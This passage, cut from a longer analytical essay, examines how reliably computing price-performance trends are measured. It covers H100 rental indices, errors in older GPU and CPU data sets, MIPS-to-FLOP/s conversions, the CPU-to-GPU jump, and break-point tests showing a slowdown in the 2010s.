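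Discounts may not explain the whole gap, and EconoTimes warns against comparing the two figures directly. The transaction index covers "neoclouds", companies that mainly rent out GPUs, and gives more weight to higher-volume rentals. The sample of advertised prices contains 36 rates from 34 providers, so a small, expensive provider may count as much as a large, cheap one.

EconoTimes does not name the publisher of either measure. Ornn, which runs a market in contracts on the price of computing, has an index of this type. Ornn's *The Financial Infrastructure for the AI Economy* describes the index as "built on real trades". 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that Ornn's hourly rate for the H100 was $3.28 on 7 September, up from $2.69 a month earlier. The index in the EconoTimes article had risen 4.6% in 30 days, so it must have been about $2.62 in mid-September. If the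 two are the same index, it fell by a fifth in little more than a week. If they are different, two measures of the same chip's rent differed by a similar amount. An average over several months would be a safer entry in a long series than either reading.

List prices were higher still. IntuitionLabs checked providers' price lists on 10 October. Runpod and Lambda, two neoclouds, listed the H100 at $3.99 an hour, and Amazon's cloud service listed it at $5.97 for capacity booked and paid for in advance. Amazon's ordinary on-demand rate was $6.88, or 2.5 times the transaction index.

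The hourly price of a chip also depends on the length of the contract. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* puts the price of an H100 on a five-year contract at 59.8% of the price on a one-month contract. For the older A100, the figure is 80.2%, so an analyst can't apply the same discount to all chips. These prices come from Ornn's analysts and are not offers that a buyer could accept.

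Publishers also disagree about which cloud providers to include. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives the largest cloud companies more weight than neoclouds and marketplaces. CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026), a draft method for an index of advertised rates, excludes the largest cloud companies. Amazon charges $6.88 and Runpod $3.99, so this choice alone could change an index substantially.

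SemiAnalysis' price history shows that such choices affect the slope as well as the level. Its composite index for the H100 fell from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026, while the midpoint of its contract range fell only from about $2.98 to $2.35. Because the chip did not change, each fall in price is an equal gain in price-performance. The gain was about 0.15 orders of magnitude a year for the composite and 0.04 for contracts. At those rates, a tenfold improvement would take about 7 years and 24 years respectively. The composite was 2.2 times the contract rate at the start and 1.2 times at the end, so q was far from constant.

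At the end of the period, from October 2025 to March 2026, the composite slipped from $2.84 to $2.80 while contract rates rose by about 38%. SemiAnalysis marked on-demand H100s as sold out from February, and a price at which nobody can rent a chip is a poor measure of what computing costs. For contract rates, SemiAnalysis surveys providers and buyers. It checks their answers against transactions, including some that it arranges itself, according to its publication *The Great GPU Shortage*.

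Prices for buying the hardware vary by a similar amount. Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index* gives a median of $40,555 per GPU for new H100 machines, but the most expensive seller asks 1.7 times as much as the cheapest. These are also advertised prices. Yicai Global's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index* (2026) reports that an analyst at Shanghai Metals Market, which publishes commodity prices, listed "opaque actual transaction prices" and "mixed pricing bases" among the problems in China's computing rental market.

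An average can also change when no individual price does. The University of Chicago's *Value Delivered* estimates what the university's computing cluster would cost at cloud list prices. Its average price per GPU-hour rises between 2023 and 2026 because the cluster went from mostly A40s to mostly H200s, which are much faster. Anyone who took that average as the price of a GPU would conclude that computing had become more expensive.

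### Errors in the older data sets

The GPU trends from before 2022 have simpler problems, some of which concern the benchmarks. AI Impacts calculated from Geekbench results that the cheapest of a few popular CPUs cost about $0.71 per billion FLOP/s. Results can differ fivefold between versions of Geekbench, so the same CPU might have come out at $0.14 or $3.55. In PassMark's CPU data, the highest scores per dollar dropped sharply at one point, probably because PassMark had adjusted the test. A trend line drawn across that date would include the adjustment as if it were a change in the CPUs.

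AI Impacts could not tell, on a brief inspection, where PassMark got its prices. If PassMark had started taking prices from different shops partway through, the slope of the trend would have changed, and AI Impacts had no way to detect the switch.

Epoch AI found 20 GPUs whose recorded FP16 speed was about 60 times lower than their FP32 speed, while every other GPU in its data was at least as fast at FP16 as at FP32. It suspected a mistake and dropped the 20 figures, but they may have been correct. Nvidia's GTX 1080, a gaming card from 2016, ran FP16 at one sixty-fourth of its FP32 speed because Nvidia gave it very few FP16 circuits. Even if the figures are correct, an analyst could leave such cards out because nobody would buy one for FP16 work, but should then also leave out every other card unsuited to the task, including those whose figures look normal.

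Epoch AI also found faults in a 2018 data set from the Median Group, another research group, which then corrected them. Epoch AI does not say what the faults were or how much they affected the trend. The Median Group reported a tenfold gain in 5.0 years, much faster than Epoch AI's 8.2 years, although Epoch AI built its data set partly from the Median Group's 223 GPUs. The two trends cover different years and different sets of GPUs, so the faults may not explain the gap.

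Missing prices are harder to deal with than wrong ones. Like AI Impacts, Epoch AI had to leave out machines without a price, and it tested whether this mattered. It had speeds for 1,848 GPUs but speeds and prices for only 470. The speed trend was almost the same in both groups, although GPUs with known prices tended to be faster. This suggests that leaving out unpriced GPUs did little to distort the speed trend, but it can't show whether those GPUs were better or worse value.

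The measured trend will be wrong if the share of machines missing from the price records changes over time. Suppose that machines without a public price offer twice the performance per dollar of the others, and that their share of the market grows from nothing to half over six years. By the end, the recorded average is too low by 0.15 orders of magnitude, half the 0.30 gap between the two groups. This lowers the measured trend by 0.025 orders of magnitude a year. Chips sold through private contracts are the obvious candidates for this kind of omission.

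### How far an error moves the slope

If an analyst draws a line between the first and last points of a series, and one of them is wrong by a factor of k, the slope changes by

log₁₀(k) / T

where T is the length of the series in years. The table gives the result in orders of magnitude a year.

| Error at one end | 6 years | 15 years | 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.29 times (advertised and transaction rents, October 2026) | 0.018 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
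| 1.7 times (dearest and cheapest seller of new H100 machines) | 0.038 | 0.015 | 0.003 |
| 2 times | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.004 |
| 5 times (Geekbench versions) | 0.116 | 0.047 | 0.009 |

An error of a factor of two over six years is therefore equivalent to 60% of the PassMark rate. Depending on its direction, it would change the time for a tenfold improvement from 12 years to 7.5 years, slightly faster than the 75-year baseline, or to 30 years. Over 75 years, the same error is negligible.

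Most trends use many machines, and then it matters a great deal whether the errors are random or one-sided. Random errors partly cancel. If each of n figures, spread evenly over T years, has an independent error with a standard deviation of σ orders of magnitude, the uncertainty in the slope is about

3.5 × σ / (T × √n).

Using four times as many machines halves the uncertainty from random errors, but errors in the same direction don't cancel, however many machines there are. The next table shows what happens to a fitted six-year trend when the errors are random, when all prices in the second half of the period are twice what they should be, and when the error in prices grows steadily from nothing to a factor of two.

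| Machines | Random errors, typically a factor of two | Prices doubled in the second half | Error growing to a factor of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | ±0.034 | −0.072 | −0.050 |
| 100 | ±0.017 | −0.075 | −0.050 |
| 400 | ±0.009 | −0.075 | −0.050 |

With 400 machines, random errors of this size have little effect on the trend, but a change of price source halfway through can remove nearly all of a trend of 0.083. The usual statistical range around a trend covers only random errors. Epoch AI's 95% range of 7.5 to 9.0 years for a tenfold gain, for example, does not allow for systematic errors in the prices.

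Random errors can also become one-sided when the analyst keeps only the best value on offer. Suppose every machine has the same true value, and the recorded figures scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.1 orders of magnitude, or about 26%. On average, the best of 10 machines will look 0.15 orders of magnitude better than it is, and the best of 100 will look 0.25 better. If the number of machines grows from 10 to 100 in six years, the best recorded value will appear to improve by about 0.016 orders of magnitude a year, even though the true value hasn't changed.

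Bergal's rule of discarding the cheapest 5% of offers prevents most of this, because the number discarded grows with the number of offers. AI Impacts' 95th percentile is less protective because it is taken from PassMark's top 50, so it tracks roughly the third-best machine however many machines there were. But this fault would make progress look too fast, so it could not have produced the slowdown.

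Raising the PassMark rate from 0.083 to the 75-year rate of 0.125 orders of magnitude a year would take a one-sided error of 0.25 orders of magnitude over six years, a factor of about 1.8. An error that large is entirely possible, since the ratio between SemiAnalysis' composite and contract prices changed by slightly more than that in two and a half years. Reaching the 25-year rate would take a factor of ten, far more than the gap between the highest and lowest H100 rents in October 2026. AI Impacts' two GPU data sets would also each need an error in the same direction and of about the same size. Bad data could plausibly explain the slowdown relative to the 75-year rate, but hardly the larger slowdown relative to the 25-year rate.

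### Why the remaining errors look believable

None of these formulas covers the bias that AI Impacts admitted to, which comes from looking for mistakes only when a result seems wrong. This bias can make the final answer less accurate than the first, even if every correction is right.

Suppose true growth is 0.083 and the data contain two errors, one that adds 0.05 to the slope and one that subtracts 0.05. The errors cancel, so the first fit gives the correct answer. But the analyst expects about 0.125, so they look for errors that might have lowered the result, then find and correct the second one. The new result is 0.133, which seems reasonable, so the analyst stops looking and leaves the first error in place.

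The direction of this bias in the 2017 result depends on what the researchers expected, which they did not record. If they expected the old trend to continue, the bias worked against finding a slowdown, which makes the slow trend they found more credible. But they also knew of reports that processor clock speeds and Moore's law had slowed, which may have made them more willing to accept a slow result. The agreement between their two data sets is also weaker evidence if they had already seen the result from one when they decided which errors to look for in the other.

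Epoch AI's decision to drop GPUs from before 2006 shows how hard it is to keep judgement out of error checking. It had good reasons, since programmers could not yet use these cards for general computing and 14 of the 15 early models it checked had no published FLOP/s figure. But the first reason it lists is that the data "just looks fishy in the graph". Removing points because they don't fit a trend makes the trend look cleaner even if the points are correct.

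Automatic rules avoid some of this, but they still accept small changes more readily than large ones. Under CF Benchmarks' draft, the index excludes a provider whose average price moves by more than 33% from its last accepted value, and then any provider more than 60% away from the median. An excluded provider returns once it is within 30% of the median. IntuitionLabs reports that Lambda's price for an H100 rose from $2.99 in 2025 to $3.99 in October 2026, an increase of 33.4%. Had Lambda made that change in one step, the rule would have excluded a real price rise as a possible error, at least for a while. The rule is still better than case-by-case judgement, because CF Benchmarks set the thresholds before anyone knew how they would affect the index.

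### Ways to find errors and limit their effect

The most direct check is to compare each figure across two independent sources. Two sources that both took their figures from the same Wikipedia table would agree perfectly even if the table were wrong. The differences between independent sources also give an estimate of the size of the errors. If both sources have independent random errors with a standard deviation of σ, the differences will have a standard deviation of 1.41 × σ. Epoch AI could have done this check when it merged partly overlapping data sets of 223 and 413 GPUs, but it removed the duplicates without reporting how well they agreed.

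An analyst who records a price should save a copy of the page and note the seller, the date and the kind of price. AI Impacts could reconstruct PassMark's history only because the Internet Archive had kept old copies. IntuitionLabs records whether each cloud price is on-demand or prepaid. Without that note, Amazon's prices of $6.88 and $5.97 for the same machine would look like an error or a price cut.

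A good test for one-sided errors is to refit the trend with each source left out in turn. If leaving out a source changes the slope by much more than its statistical uncertainty, the result depends on that source, and its figures deserve a closer look. Every fit has to cover the same years, or the analyst may confuse a bad source with a period of faster progress. Applied to Epoch AI's data, this test would show how much the trend depends on the Median Group's figures.

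The believable-result bias needs a different remedy, which is to keep the person checking the data from seeing how the corrections change the trend. One way is to write down the rules for excluding machines, check the records against their sources in random order, and fit the line only after the checking is finished. The sample checked should be random because checking only surprising values will miss wrong figures that look plausible. The analyst can then publish the slope before and after the corrections, with a list of every change. Outsiders can repeat the work only if they have the data. Epoch AI published the code for its GPU trend but said it could not release the data set.

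## Looking for growth between two data series

Grace suggested an unrecorded burst of growth, which could have happened in years that neither the old series nor the new one covers, or on machines that one of them leaves out. To look for it, an analyst has to compare the levels of the two series as well as their slopes, and the levels are much less certain.

### The older series

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, compiled the longest series. His *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) covers 253 devices, from the abacus to the personal computers of 2006. Its unit is the speed of a person calculating by hand, who takes about seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. An earlier version, *The Progress of Computing* (2002), used a larger unit, equal to twenty additions of 32-bit numbers a second, and set a million of these units equal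 to one MIPS.

No single test works for both an adding machine and a Dell, so Nordhaus linked several. For the earliest devices he used addition time. For some later ones he used a formula by the roboticist Hans Moravec:

power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length ÷ 2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) ÷ 8]

The numerator estimates how many bits of information an operation yields. The denominator is the average time an operation takes, assuming a program does seven additions for every multiplication. For computers up to the 1970s, Nordhaus used a formula that also counts the time spent on input and output, and for recent ones he used benchmarks.

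Small errors at each link could have added up, so he checked the two ends of the chain against each other. A 1.7 GHz Dell did a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. It was 470 billion times as fast as a person by Moravec's formula, and 410 billion times as fast by the linked index. The two figures are very close for a span of eleven orders of magnitude, although the check covers only addition and multiplication.

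Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published their series in a 2008 Future of Humanity Institute report on simulating brains, using computer prices and speeds compiled by John McCallum. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber, 2014) extended an existing MIPS series with CPU data from hardware websites. In its 2015 survey, AI Impacts compared these series with a short Wikipedia table that it considered dubious.

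| Series | Unit | Last data | Tenfold time, whole period | Tenfold time, latest part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | Computations per second | 2006 | 5.1 years (from 1945) | 3.8 years (from 1995) |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | MIPS | about 2002 | 5.6 years | 3.5 years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | FLOP/s | about 2002 | 7.7 years | no estimate |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber | MIPS | 2014 | 5.2 years (from 1940) | 4.0 years (from 2000) |
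| Wikipedia | FLOP/s | 2015 | 3.9 years (from 1961) | 3.2 years (from 1997) |

The recent rates agree fairly well, so AI Impacts adopted four years as its 25-year baseline. But the series share much of their data. Nordhaus drew on Moravec's list, as did Muehlhauser and Rieber. That list had grown to 150 computers by 1998 (Moravec, *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*). AI Impacts considered Sandberg and Bostrom's series more independent because it came from McCallum, but Nordhaus's 2007 paper also used McCallum's figures for machines up to 2003.

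Growth was also much less steady than a single rate implies. Nordhaus estimated a tenfold gain every 10.7 years for 1975–85, nearly as slow as the PassMark trend, but every 3.1 years for 1985–95. He could not explain the slow period. Sandberg and Bostrom also found a slow period, and suggested that manufacturers were selling many cheap home computers with weak processors. If so, a change in the mix of machines made progress look slow for a decade before the fast trend resumed.

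The sources differ more in their levels than in their growth rates. Sandberg and Bostrom put performance in 2007 at about 1 MIPS per dollar, while Muehlhauser and Rieber's trend gives about 11 for the same year. The lower figure is probably the end of a straight line that Sandberg and Bostrom fitted to accelerating data, which would put it below the newest machines. Reading levels off a chart can introduce even larger errors. AI Impacts found that the price axis on a chart in Nordhaus's 2001 paper was off by about seven orders of magnitude, equivalent to 28 years of progress at a tenfold gain every four years.

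### Cheaper than the trend, and sometimes dearer

AI Impacts' *Current FLOPS prices* reports that the cheapest GPUs cost about $0.03 per GFLOPS (a billion FLOP/s) in November 2017. How surprising that price is depends on which earlier trend one extends.

Nordhaus found that an IBM supercomputer, at about $30,000 per GFLOPS, cost 34 times as much for its performance as a 2004 Dell, which puts the Dell at about $880 per GFLOPS. At a tenfold gain every four years, that price would have fallen to about $0.49 by 2017, 16 times what AI Impacts found. Sandberg and Bostrom's price for 2007 works out at about $430 per GFLOPS. Extending it at their slower FLOP/s rate gives about $22 for 2017, more than 700 times the AI Impacts figure. The two predictions differ by a factor of 44, so at least one of the old trends was a poor guide to the level of prices.

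An earlier post, Grace (2015), found the opposite. It converted Moravec's trend to about $1 per GFLOPS for 2015, but the cheapest hardware Grace and her colleagues had found cost about $3, so hardware looked three times as expensive as predicted. However, AI Impacts' *2015 FLOPS prices* (2018) reports that later records put prices below $1 from 2008 onward. AI Impacts did not resolve the conflict, and noted that the measurements were not entirely comparable. The 2015 search may have missed the cheapest graphics cards. Hardware can therefore look expensive or cheap against the same trend, depending on which price list an analyst uses.

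### Measuring growth across the gap

The test for unseen growth takes four steps.

1. Convert both series to the same unit.
2. Take the last level of the old series, P₁ in year t₁, and the first level of the new one, P₂ in year t₂.
3. Calculate growth in the gap = (log₁₀ P₂ − log₁₀ P₁) ÷ (t₂ − t₁).
4. Compare the result with the old rate. If it is much higher, either there was unseen growth or the conversion is wrong.

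In the old series, a 2004 Dell cost $880 per GFLOPS. The new series, AI Impacts' GPU data, begins in 2011. Working backwards from $0.03 in 2017 at the PassMark rate gives a 2011 price of about $0.095. The price therefore fell by a factor of about 9,300 in seven years. That is 3.97 orders of magnitude, or 0.57 a year, more than twice the old rate of 0.25.

The table repeats the test for two other pairs. The last row compares CPUs with CPUs, using the final level in Muehlhauser and Rieber's data, about 630 MIPS per dollar. Sandberg and Bostrom's conversion, MFLOPS = 2.3 × MIPS^0.89 (an MFLOPS is a million FLOP/s), turns this into about $3 per GFLOPS for a $1,000 computer.

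| Old level | New level | Gap in orders of magnitude | Growth a year | Tenfold time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, 2004: $880 | GPUs, 2011: $0.095 | 3.97 | 0.57 | 1.8 years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2007: $430 | GPUs, 2011: $0.095 | 3.66 | 0.91 | 1.1 years |
| Nordhaus, 2004: $880 | CPUs, 2014: $3 | 2.47 | 0.25 | 4.1 years |

The first two rows seem to show a burst of very fast growth, but the third shows only the old rate. AI Impacts gave a higher price for CPUs in 2015, at least $11 per GFLOPS, which would lower the growth rate in the third row to about 0.17. With either price, the burst appears only when the new series consists of GPUs.

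All these results depend on the conversion, and the published conversions disagree. Nordhaus counted one floating-point operation as 475 of his units, so a 10,000-MIPS computer equals about 3.2 GFLOPS. Under Sandberg and Bostrom's formula, the same computer equals 8.4 GFLOPS, nearly three times as much. A threefold error is 0.48 orders of magnitude, or about two years of growth at the old rate and six at the PassMark rate. Over a seven-year gap, it changes the calculated growth by 0.07 orders of magnitude a year.

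The error can be far larger for single machines, because Sandberg and Bostrom found that the ratio of FLOPS to MIPS varied by a factor of at least 100 between computers. A hundredfold error equals eight years of growth at the old rate or 24 years at the PassMark rate. An analyst should therefore convert the average of many machines, not just the last one in the series.

Even a single source can give inconsistent levels. Nordhaus puts the cost of computing in 2006 at about $6 × 10⁻¹¹ per million computations. He calculates such costs by charging 20% of a computer's price each year for interest and depreciation and spreading it over 2,000 hours of use. Reversing that calculation gives about $1,030 per GFLOPS. But if the Dell cost $880 in 2004, at the old rate the price should have fallen to about $280 by 2006. Starting from the 2006 figure would make the apparent burst larger.

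### The move from CPUs to GPUs

Data exist for the years between 2004 and 2011. Muehlhauser and Rieber's CPU data cover them and show a tenfold time of about four years, although AI Impacts noticed an apparent sharp decline at the very end. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, also cover the period. They matched CPU prices to scores on the SPEC benchmarks, and joined three versions of the benchmark using machines that had scores on more than one. They found that the fall in the cost of computing slowed from the mid-2010s but not before. Because they priced chips while Nordhaus priced whole computers, their levels can't simply be added to the end of his series.

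Epoch AI's GPU series begins in 2006, so its average tenfold time of 8.2 years also includes any burst of progress among GPUs after that date. The unseen growth therefore most likely lies in the difference between the two kinds of machine.

Early graphics cards did large amounts of arithmetic, but programmers could not readily use it for anything except graphics. Epoch AI cites a comment that dates general-purpose GPUs to 2005 and CUDA, Nvidia's system for writing general programs for its GPUs, to 2007. Makers began publishing speeds in FLOP/s at about the same time. Epoch AI found no FLOP/s figure for Nvidia's GeForce 7900 GX2, from 2006, but did find one for the GeForce 8800 GTX from the same year. A trend line for GPUs therefore can't reliably start before the mid-2000s.

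In a footnote to their 2008 report, Sandberg and Bostrom mentioned a debate over whether consumer GPUs had reached about $0.2 per GFLOPS, which would have been more than a thousand times cheaper than their own trend for ordinary computers. They added that brain simulation could gain several orders of magnitude if it could run on such chips, but they left GPUs out of the trend.

The date of the jump depends on the user. In a comment on the forum post *How rapidly are GPUs improving in price performance*, one reader dates it to 2012, when AI researchers took up GPUs, and says performance immediately rose 50-fold. The reader gives no source, but the series above imply a similar gap in 2014, when CPUs cost about $3 per GFLOPS and GPUs about $0.05, a ratio of nearly 60. A program that can't divide its work into many parallel calculations gained nothing from the switch, so there was no hidden growth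 for its users.

Much of the jump also comes from comparing unlike things. The Dell's price covers a whole computer, while the GPU's covers only a card. According to Nordhaus, a Dell desktop cost $809 in late 2005, and the processor inside it cost $218. The GPU's speed is a peak figure, and Cotra assumed users get about a third of it. The Dell's speed may also be for FP64, while the GPU's is for FP32, which is typically twice as fast on an ordinary processor. The next table applies these corrections one after another. It shows how far GPU prices in 2011 were below the old four-year trend, and when that advantage would run out if they then fell at the PassMark rate.

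| Correction | Advantage over the old trend in 2011 | Year it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 165 times | 2024 |
| Count only the processor's share of the Dell's price | 44 times | 2021 |
| Also assume that GPUs deliver a third of peak speed | 15 times | 2018 |
| Also assume that the Dell's figure is for FP64 | 7 times | 2016 |

The corrections are rough, but some jump remains after all of them. A real, one-time gain from switching to a different kind of chip could therefore explain a large part of Grace's puzzle.

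### How long a jump can hide a slower trend

The dates in the last column come from a simple formula. If a jump puts prices J orders of magnitude ahead of the old trend, and growth then continues at a slower rate, the advantage lasts for

J ÷ (old rate − new rate) years.

With rates of 0.25 and 0.083 orders of magnitude a year, each order of magnitude of lead over the old trend lasts six years. At Epoch AI's faster GPU rate of 0.122, it lasts nearly eight, and the dates in the table move to between 2018 and 2028. Until the lead runs out, a buyer gets at least as much computing for a dollar as the old trend would have given, even though progress has slowed.

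For this reason, a long chart that joins the two kinds of machine can mislead. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* adds one graphics card from 2023 to a well-known chart of the twentieth century by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. The card, AMD's RX 7600, reached 21.4 trillion FLOP/s for $269.99, or about $0.013 per GFLOPS. The paper concludes that the trend had continued "essentially unabated."

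Measured from the 2004 Dell, the price fell tenfold every 3.9 years, which seems to support that, but most of the fall had happened by 2017. From that year's $0.03 to the RX 7600, the price fell at a rate of tenfold every 16 years or so, or about every 13 after allowing for inflation. The card is almost exactly on the old trend line because the slow growth had offset nearly all of the uncorrected jump by 2023.

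Unseen growth before 2011 can therefore mean that buyers fell behind the old trend later, but it doesn't remove the slower trend. That trend had not recovered by 2019, when AI Impacts found no GPU that beat the 2017 minimum at its release price.

The reader who described the 50-fold jump concludes instead that slow progress within one kind of hardware is weak evidence about overall progress, because AI computing often moves from one kind to another. This is a serious objection, because Nordhaus's long-run average includes several such moves, from relays to vacuum tubes to transistors to microprocessors. A 50-fold jump every 15 years would add 0.11 orders of magnitude a year. Added to the PassMark rate, that would make the cost of computing fall tenfold about every five years, the same as Nordhaus's average since 1945.

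But earlier progress was fast without a new kind of chip. Nordhaus points out that the gains of the three decades before his 2007 paper came from improving a single technology, microprocessors descended from one that Intel introduced in 1971. The spread of cheap personal computers may explain some of those gains, but when Sandberg and Bostrom compared only computers in the same price range, a tenfold improvement still took 4.3 to 7.1 years, much less than the 10 to 16 years that AI Impacts found for GPUs.

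## Testing whether the trend line bends

Old and new data sets differ in units, prices and machines, which makes them hard to compare. Looking for a change of slope within a single data set avoids most of these problems. The GPU data that Epoch AI assembled in 2022 cover enough years to try this. Epoch AI fitted one straight line to them and got a rate close to the 75-year baseline. Diane Coyle and Lucy Hampton of the University of Cambridge let the line bend at 2015 and found that progress afterwards was little more than half as fast as before.

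### One line or two

A steady trend is a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log₁₀(price-performance) = a + b × year + error

To allow for a bend, the analyst adds a term:

log₁₀(price-performance) = a + b × year + c × (years since the break) + error

"Years since the break" is zero until the break date and then rises by one each year. The slope is b before the break and b + c after it, so a slowdown makes c negative. The analyst divides the estimate of c by its standard error, which measures how far random scatter could have moved it. If the trend were straight, the ratio would be above 2 or below −2 in only about 5% of data sets.

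This test is needed even when one straight line fits the data closely. If growth fell from 0.142 to 0.081 orders of magnitude a year halfway through 15 years of data with no scatter, a single straight line would still account for 98% of the variation.

The two segments have to meet at the break, so this model cannot represent a sudden jump. If price-performance jumped one year and then grew at its old rate, the fitted line might still bend. An analyst who suspects a jump should add a separate term for it.

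Testing many possible dates for a break makes a false positive more likely. An analyst who ran ten independent tests on a straight trend, each at the 5% significance level, would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" break. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real risk is lower, but it is still well above 5%. It is safer to choose the date in advance, for a reason unrelated to the data, or to require stronger evidence for a date found by searching.

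### Which chips to include

In a 2022 study, Epoch AI fitted one trend line to 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, counting each model once. It then repeated the fit for two smaller groups of GPUs.

| GPUs | Number | Doubling time | 95% interval | Orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 470 | 2.46 years | 2.24 to 2.72 | 0.122 |
| Used in machine learning | 26 | 2.07 years | 1.54 to 3.13 | 0.146 |
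| Best value each month | 57 | 2.95 years | 2.54 to 3.52 | 0.102 |

Epoch AI identified 42 machine-learning GPUs from 75 papers on milestone systems, and its data included 26 of those GPUs. The faster trend among these GPUs may partly reflect a change in what laboratories bought, because the older ones were of middling value for their time and the newer ones were among the best. A move from the average chip to one with 2.3 times the performance per dollar would produce the whole gap between 0.122 and 0.146 over the period. The difference was not statistically significant. Epoch AI settled on a doubling time of about 2.5 years, and considered anything below two years or above three implausible.

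The trend for the best-value GPUs was significantly slower than the overall trend. Over 15 years, the difference between 0.122 and 0.102 orders of magnitude per year adds up to a factor of two, so the average GPU's performance per dollar doubled relative to that of the best. A buyer who always looked for the cheapest computing therefore saw slower progress than the average suggests.

Researchers also use "top" to mean the fastest chip at any price. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025, with prices for 68. Performance per dollar grew by 41% a year at FP16 and 31% at FP32, counting tensor cores once they became available. For the fastest GPU of each year, it grew two to three percentage points more slowly. These GPUs gained speed faster than the rest of the range, but their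 launch prices also rose faster, by 23% a year compared with 15%. The prices are not adjusted for inflation, so real progress was slightly faster.

Del Sozzo and colleagues restricted their sample to Nvidia's data-centre GPUs because they thought broader samples gave too much weight to chips that few people use. But their regression also counts each model once, so a minor variant of the H100 has as much influence as the H100 itself. Weighting each chip by the money spent on it solves that problem but creates other problems, which the most recent series illustrates.

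The same percentage can describe different rates of improvement in different studies. Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*, gave that figure for leading data-centre chips. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), which refits Epoch AI's hardware data, reports a 30% annual fall in the cost of FP16 performance. Performance per dollar doubles in 2.6 years at the first rate but in 1.9 years at the second, because a 30% fall in cost is a 43% rise in performance per dollar.

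### A break in 2015

Coyle and Hampton took Epoch AI's GPU data, converted performance per dollar into cost per unit of performance, and added a break in the trend at the start of 2015. The cost fell by 0.142 orders of magnitude per year before the break and by 0.081 after it. A tenfold improvement takes 7 years at the first rate and just over 12 at the second.

The cost of GPU computing fell by 28% a year before 2015 and by 17% a year afterwards. The paper reports these rates as 14.2% and 8.1% because it gives the annual change in the base-10 logarithm, multiplied by 100.

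The evidence for some change is fairly good. The 95% intervals for the earlier rate (0.123 to 0.162) and the later rate (0.050 to 0.113) do not overlap. The change in slope, 0.061, is about 2.7 times its standard error, and a change that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if the slope had stayed the same. The size of the change is much less certain, because the later interval is consistent with the cost taking anywhere from 9 to 20 years to fall tenfold.

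Epoch AI's single straight line gives 0.122, which lies between the two rates. It fits the whole period reasonably well, but by 2021 it probably overstated current progress in FP32 performance per dollar.

Coyle and Hampton used the same two break dates, 2005 and 2015, for all their series, rather than searching for the date that gave the largest slowdown. The first follows the end of Dennard scaling, which had let engineers shrink transistors and run them faster without making the chip hotter. The second simply divides the period into roughly equal parts. They didn't let an algorithm choose the dates because it would have picked different ones for different series, making the results hard to compare.

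In an appendix, they repeated the analysis with breaks in 2006, 2013 and 2017, which they took from percentiles of the CPU data. The table gives the fall in cost in orders of magnitude per year, with CPU rates averaged over four benchmarks.

| Period | GPUs | GPU tenfold time | CPUs | CPU tenfold time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2013 | 0.142 | 7 years | 0.125 | 8 years |
| 2013–2017 | 0.122 | 8 years | −0.020 | none: cost rose slightly |
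| 2017–2022 | 0.062 | 16 years | 0.064 | 16 years |

GPU improvement still slows with these dates, but most of the change comes after 2017. CPU improvement stalls between 2013 and 2017 and then resumes. The data therefore support a slowdown sometime in the 2010s much better than they support any exact year for it.

The later date for GPUs also makes explanations other than slower technical progress more plausible. Nvidia introduced tensor cores in 2017, but the FP32 figures in these data exclude them, and the last two years of the data overlap with the graphics card shortage.

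Neither set of dates fits well with AI Impacts' finding that progress was already slow in 2011. From 2011 to 2017, GPUs would have improved about 5.4-fold at Coyle and Hampton's rates, compared with 3.2-fold at the PassMark rate. If Coyle and Hampton's larger data set is right, AI Impacts underestimated progress in that period, but its estimate was close to the rate in the years that followed.

### CPU results by benchmark

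For CPUs, Coyle and Hampton used four scores from SPEC, an industry body that builds its tests from real applications. Two measure integer work and two measure floating-point work. In each pair, "rate" measures how much work the machine completes in a given time while running many copies of a program, and "speed" measures how quickly it finishes one task. Chips with many cores do much better on rate.

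The table converts their results into ordinary yearly percentage changes in the cost of computing.

| SPEC score | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer, rate | −44% | −22% | −11% |
| Integer, speed | −22% | −13% | −5% |
| Floating-point, rate | −45% | −21% | −9% |
| Floating-point, speed | −30% | −17% | +15% |
| Average | −36% | −19% | −3% |

The 5% fall in the cost of integer speed after 2015 is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Coyle and Hampton report an average fall of 1.4% for that period because they use base-10 logarithms, but the actual fall was 3.2% a year. At that rate, a tenfold improvement would take about 71 years.

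Most of this near-standstill comes from the floating-point speed score. The other three scores average a fall of about 9% a year after 2015, and at that rate a tenfold gain takes 26 years. That is much slower than the 19% a year of the previous decade, but computing on CPUs was still getting cheaper.

Coyle and Hampton suggest that the cost of floating-point speed may have risen because of growing demand for floating-point work, including AI, and disruptions to supply after 2020. A change in the sample may also have contributed. In their larger set of about 4,900 scores, floating-point speed still improved by about 14% a year after 2015. If the 208 observations with prices improved at the same pace, their prices must have risen by about 30% a year for cost per unit of performance to rise by 15% a year. This could mean that the later data contain more expensive server chips, or more machines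 with several chips. For those machines, Coyle and Hampton multiplied the price of one chip by the number of chips, which they say probably overstates the cost.

The working paper dates the slowdown to the mid-2010s, but the table already shows a large one after 2005. This earlier slowdown is statistically significant for every score except integer speed. With breaks in 2006, 2013 and 2017, it nearly disappears, and the average rate falls only from 0.150 to 0.125 orders of magnitude a year. The period before the first break is short, so moving that break can change the period's slope a lot.

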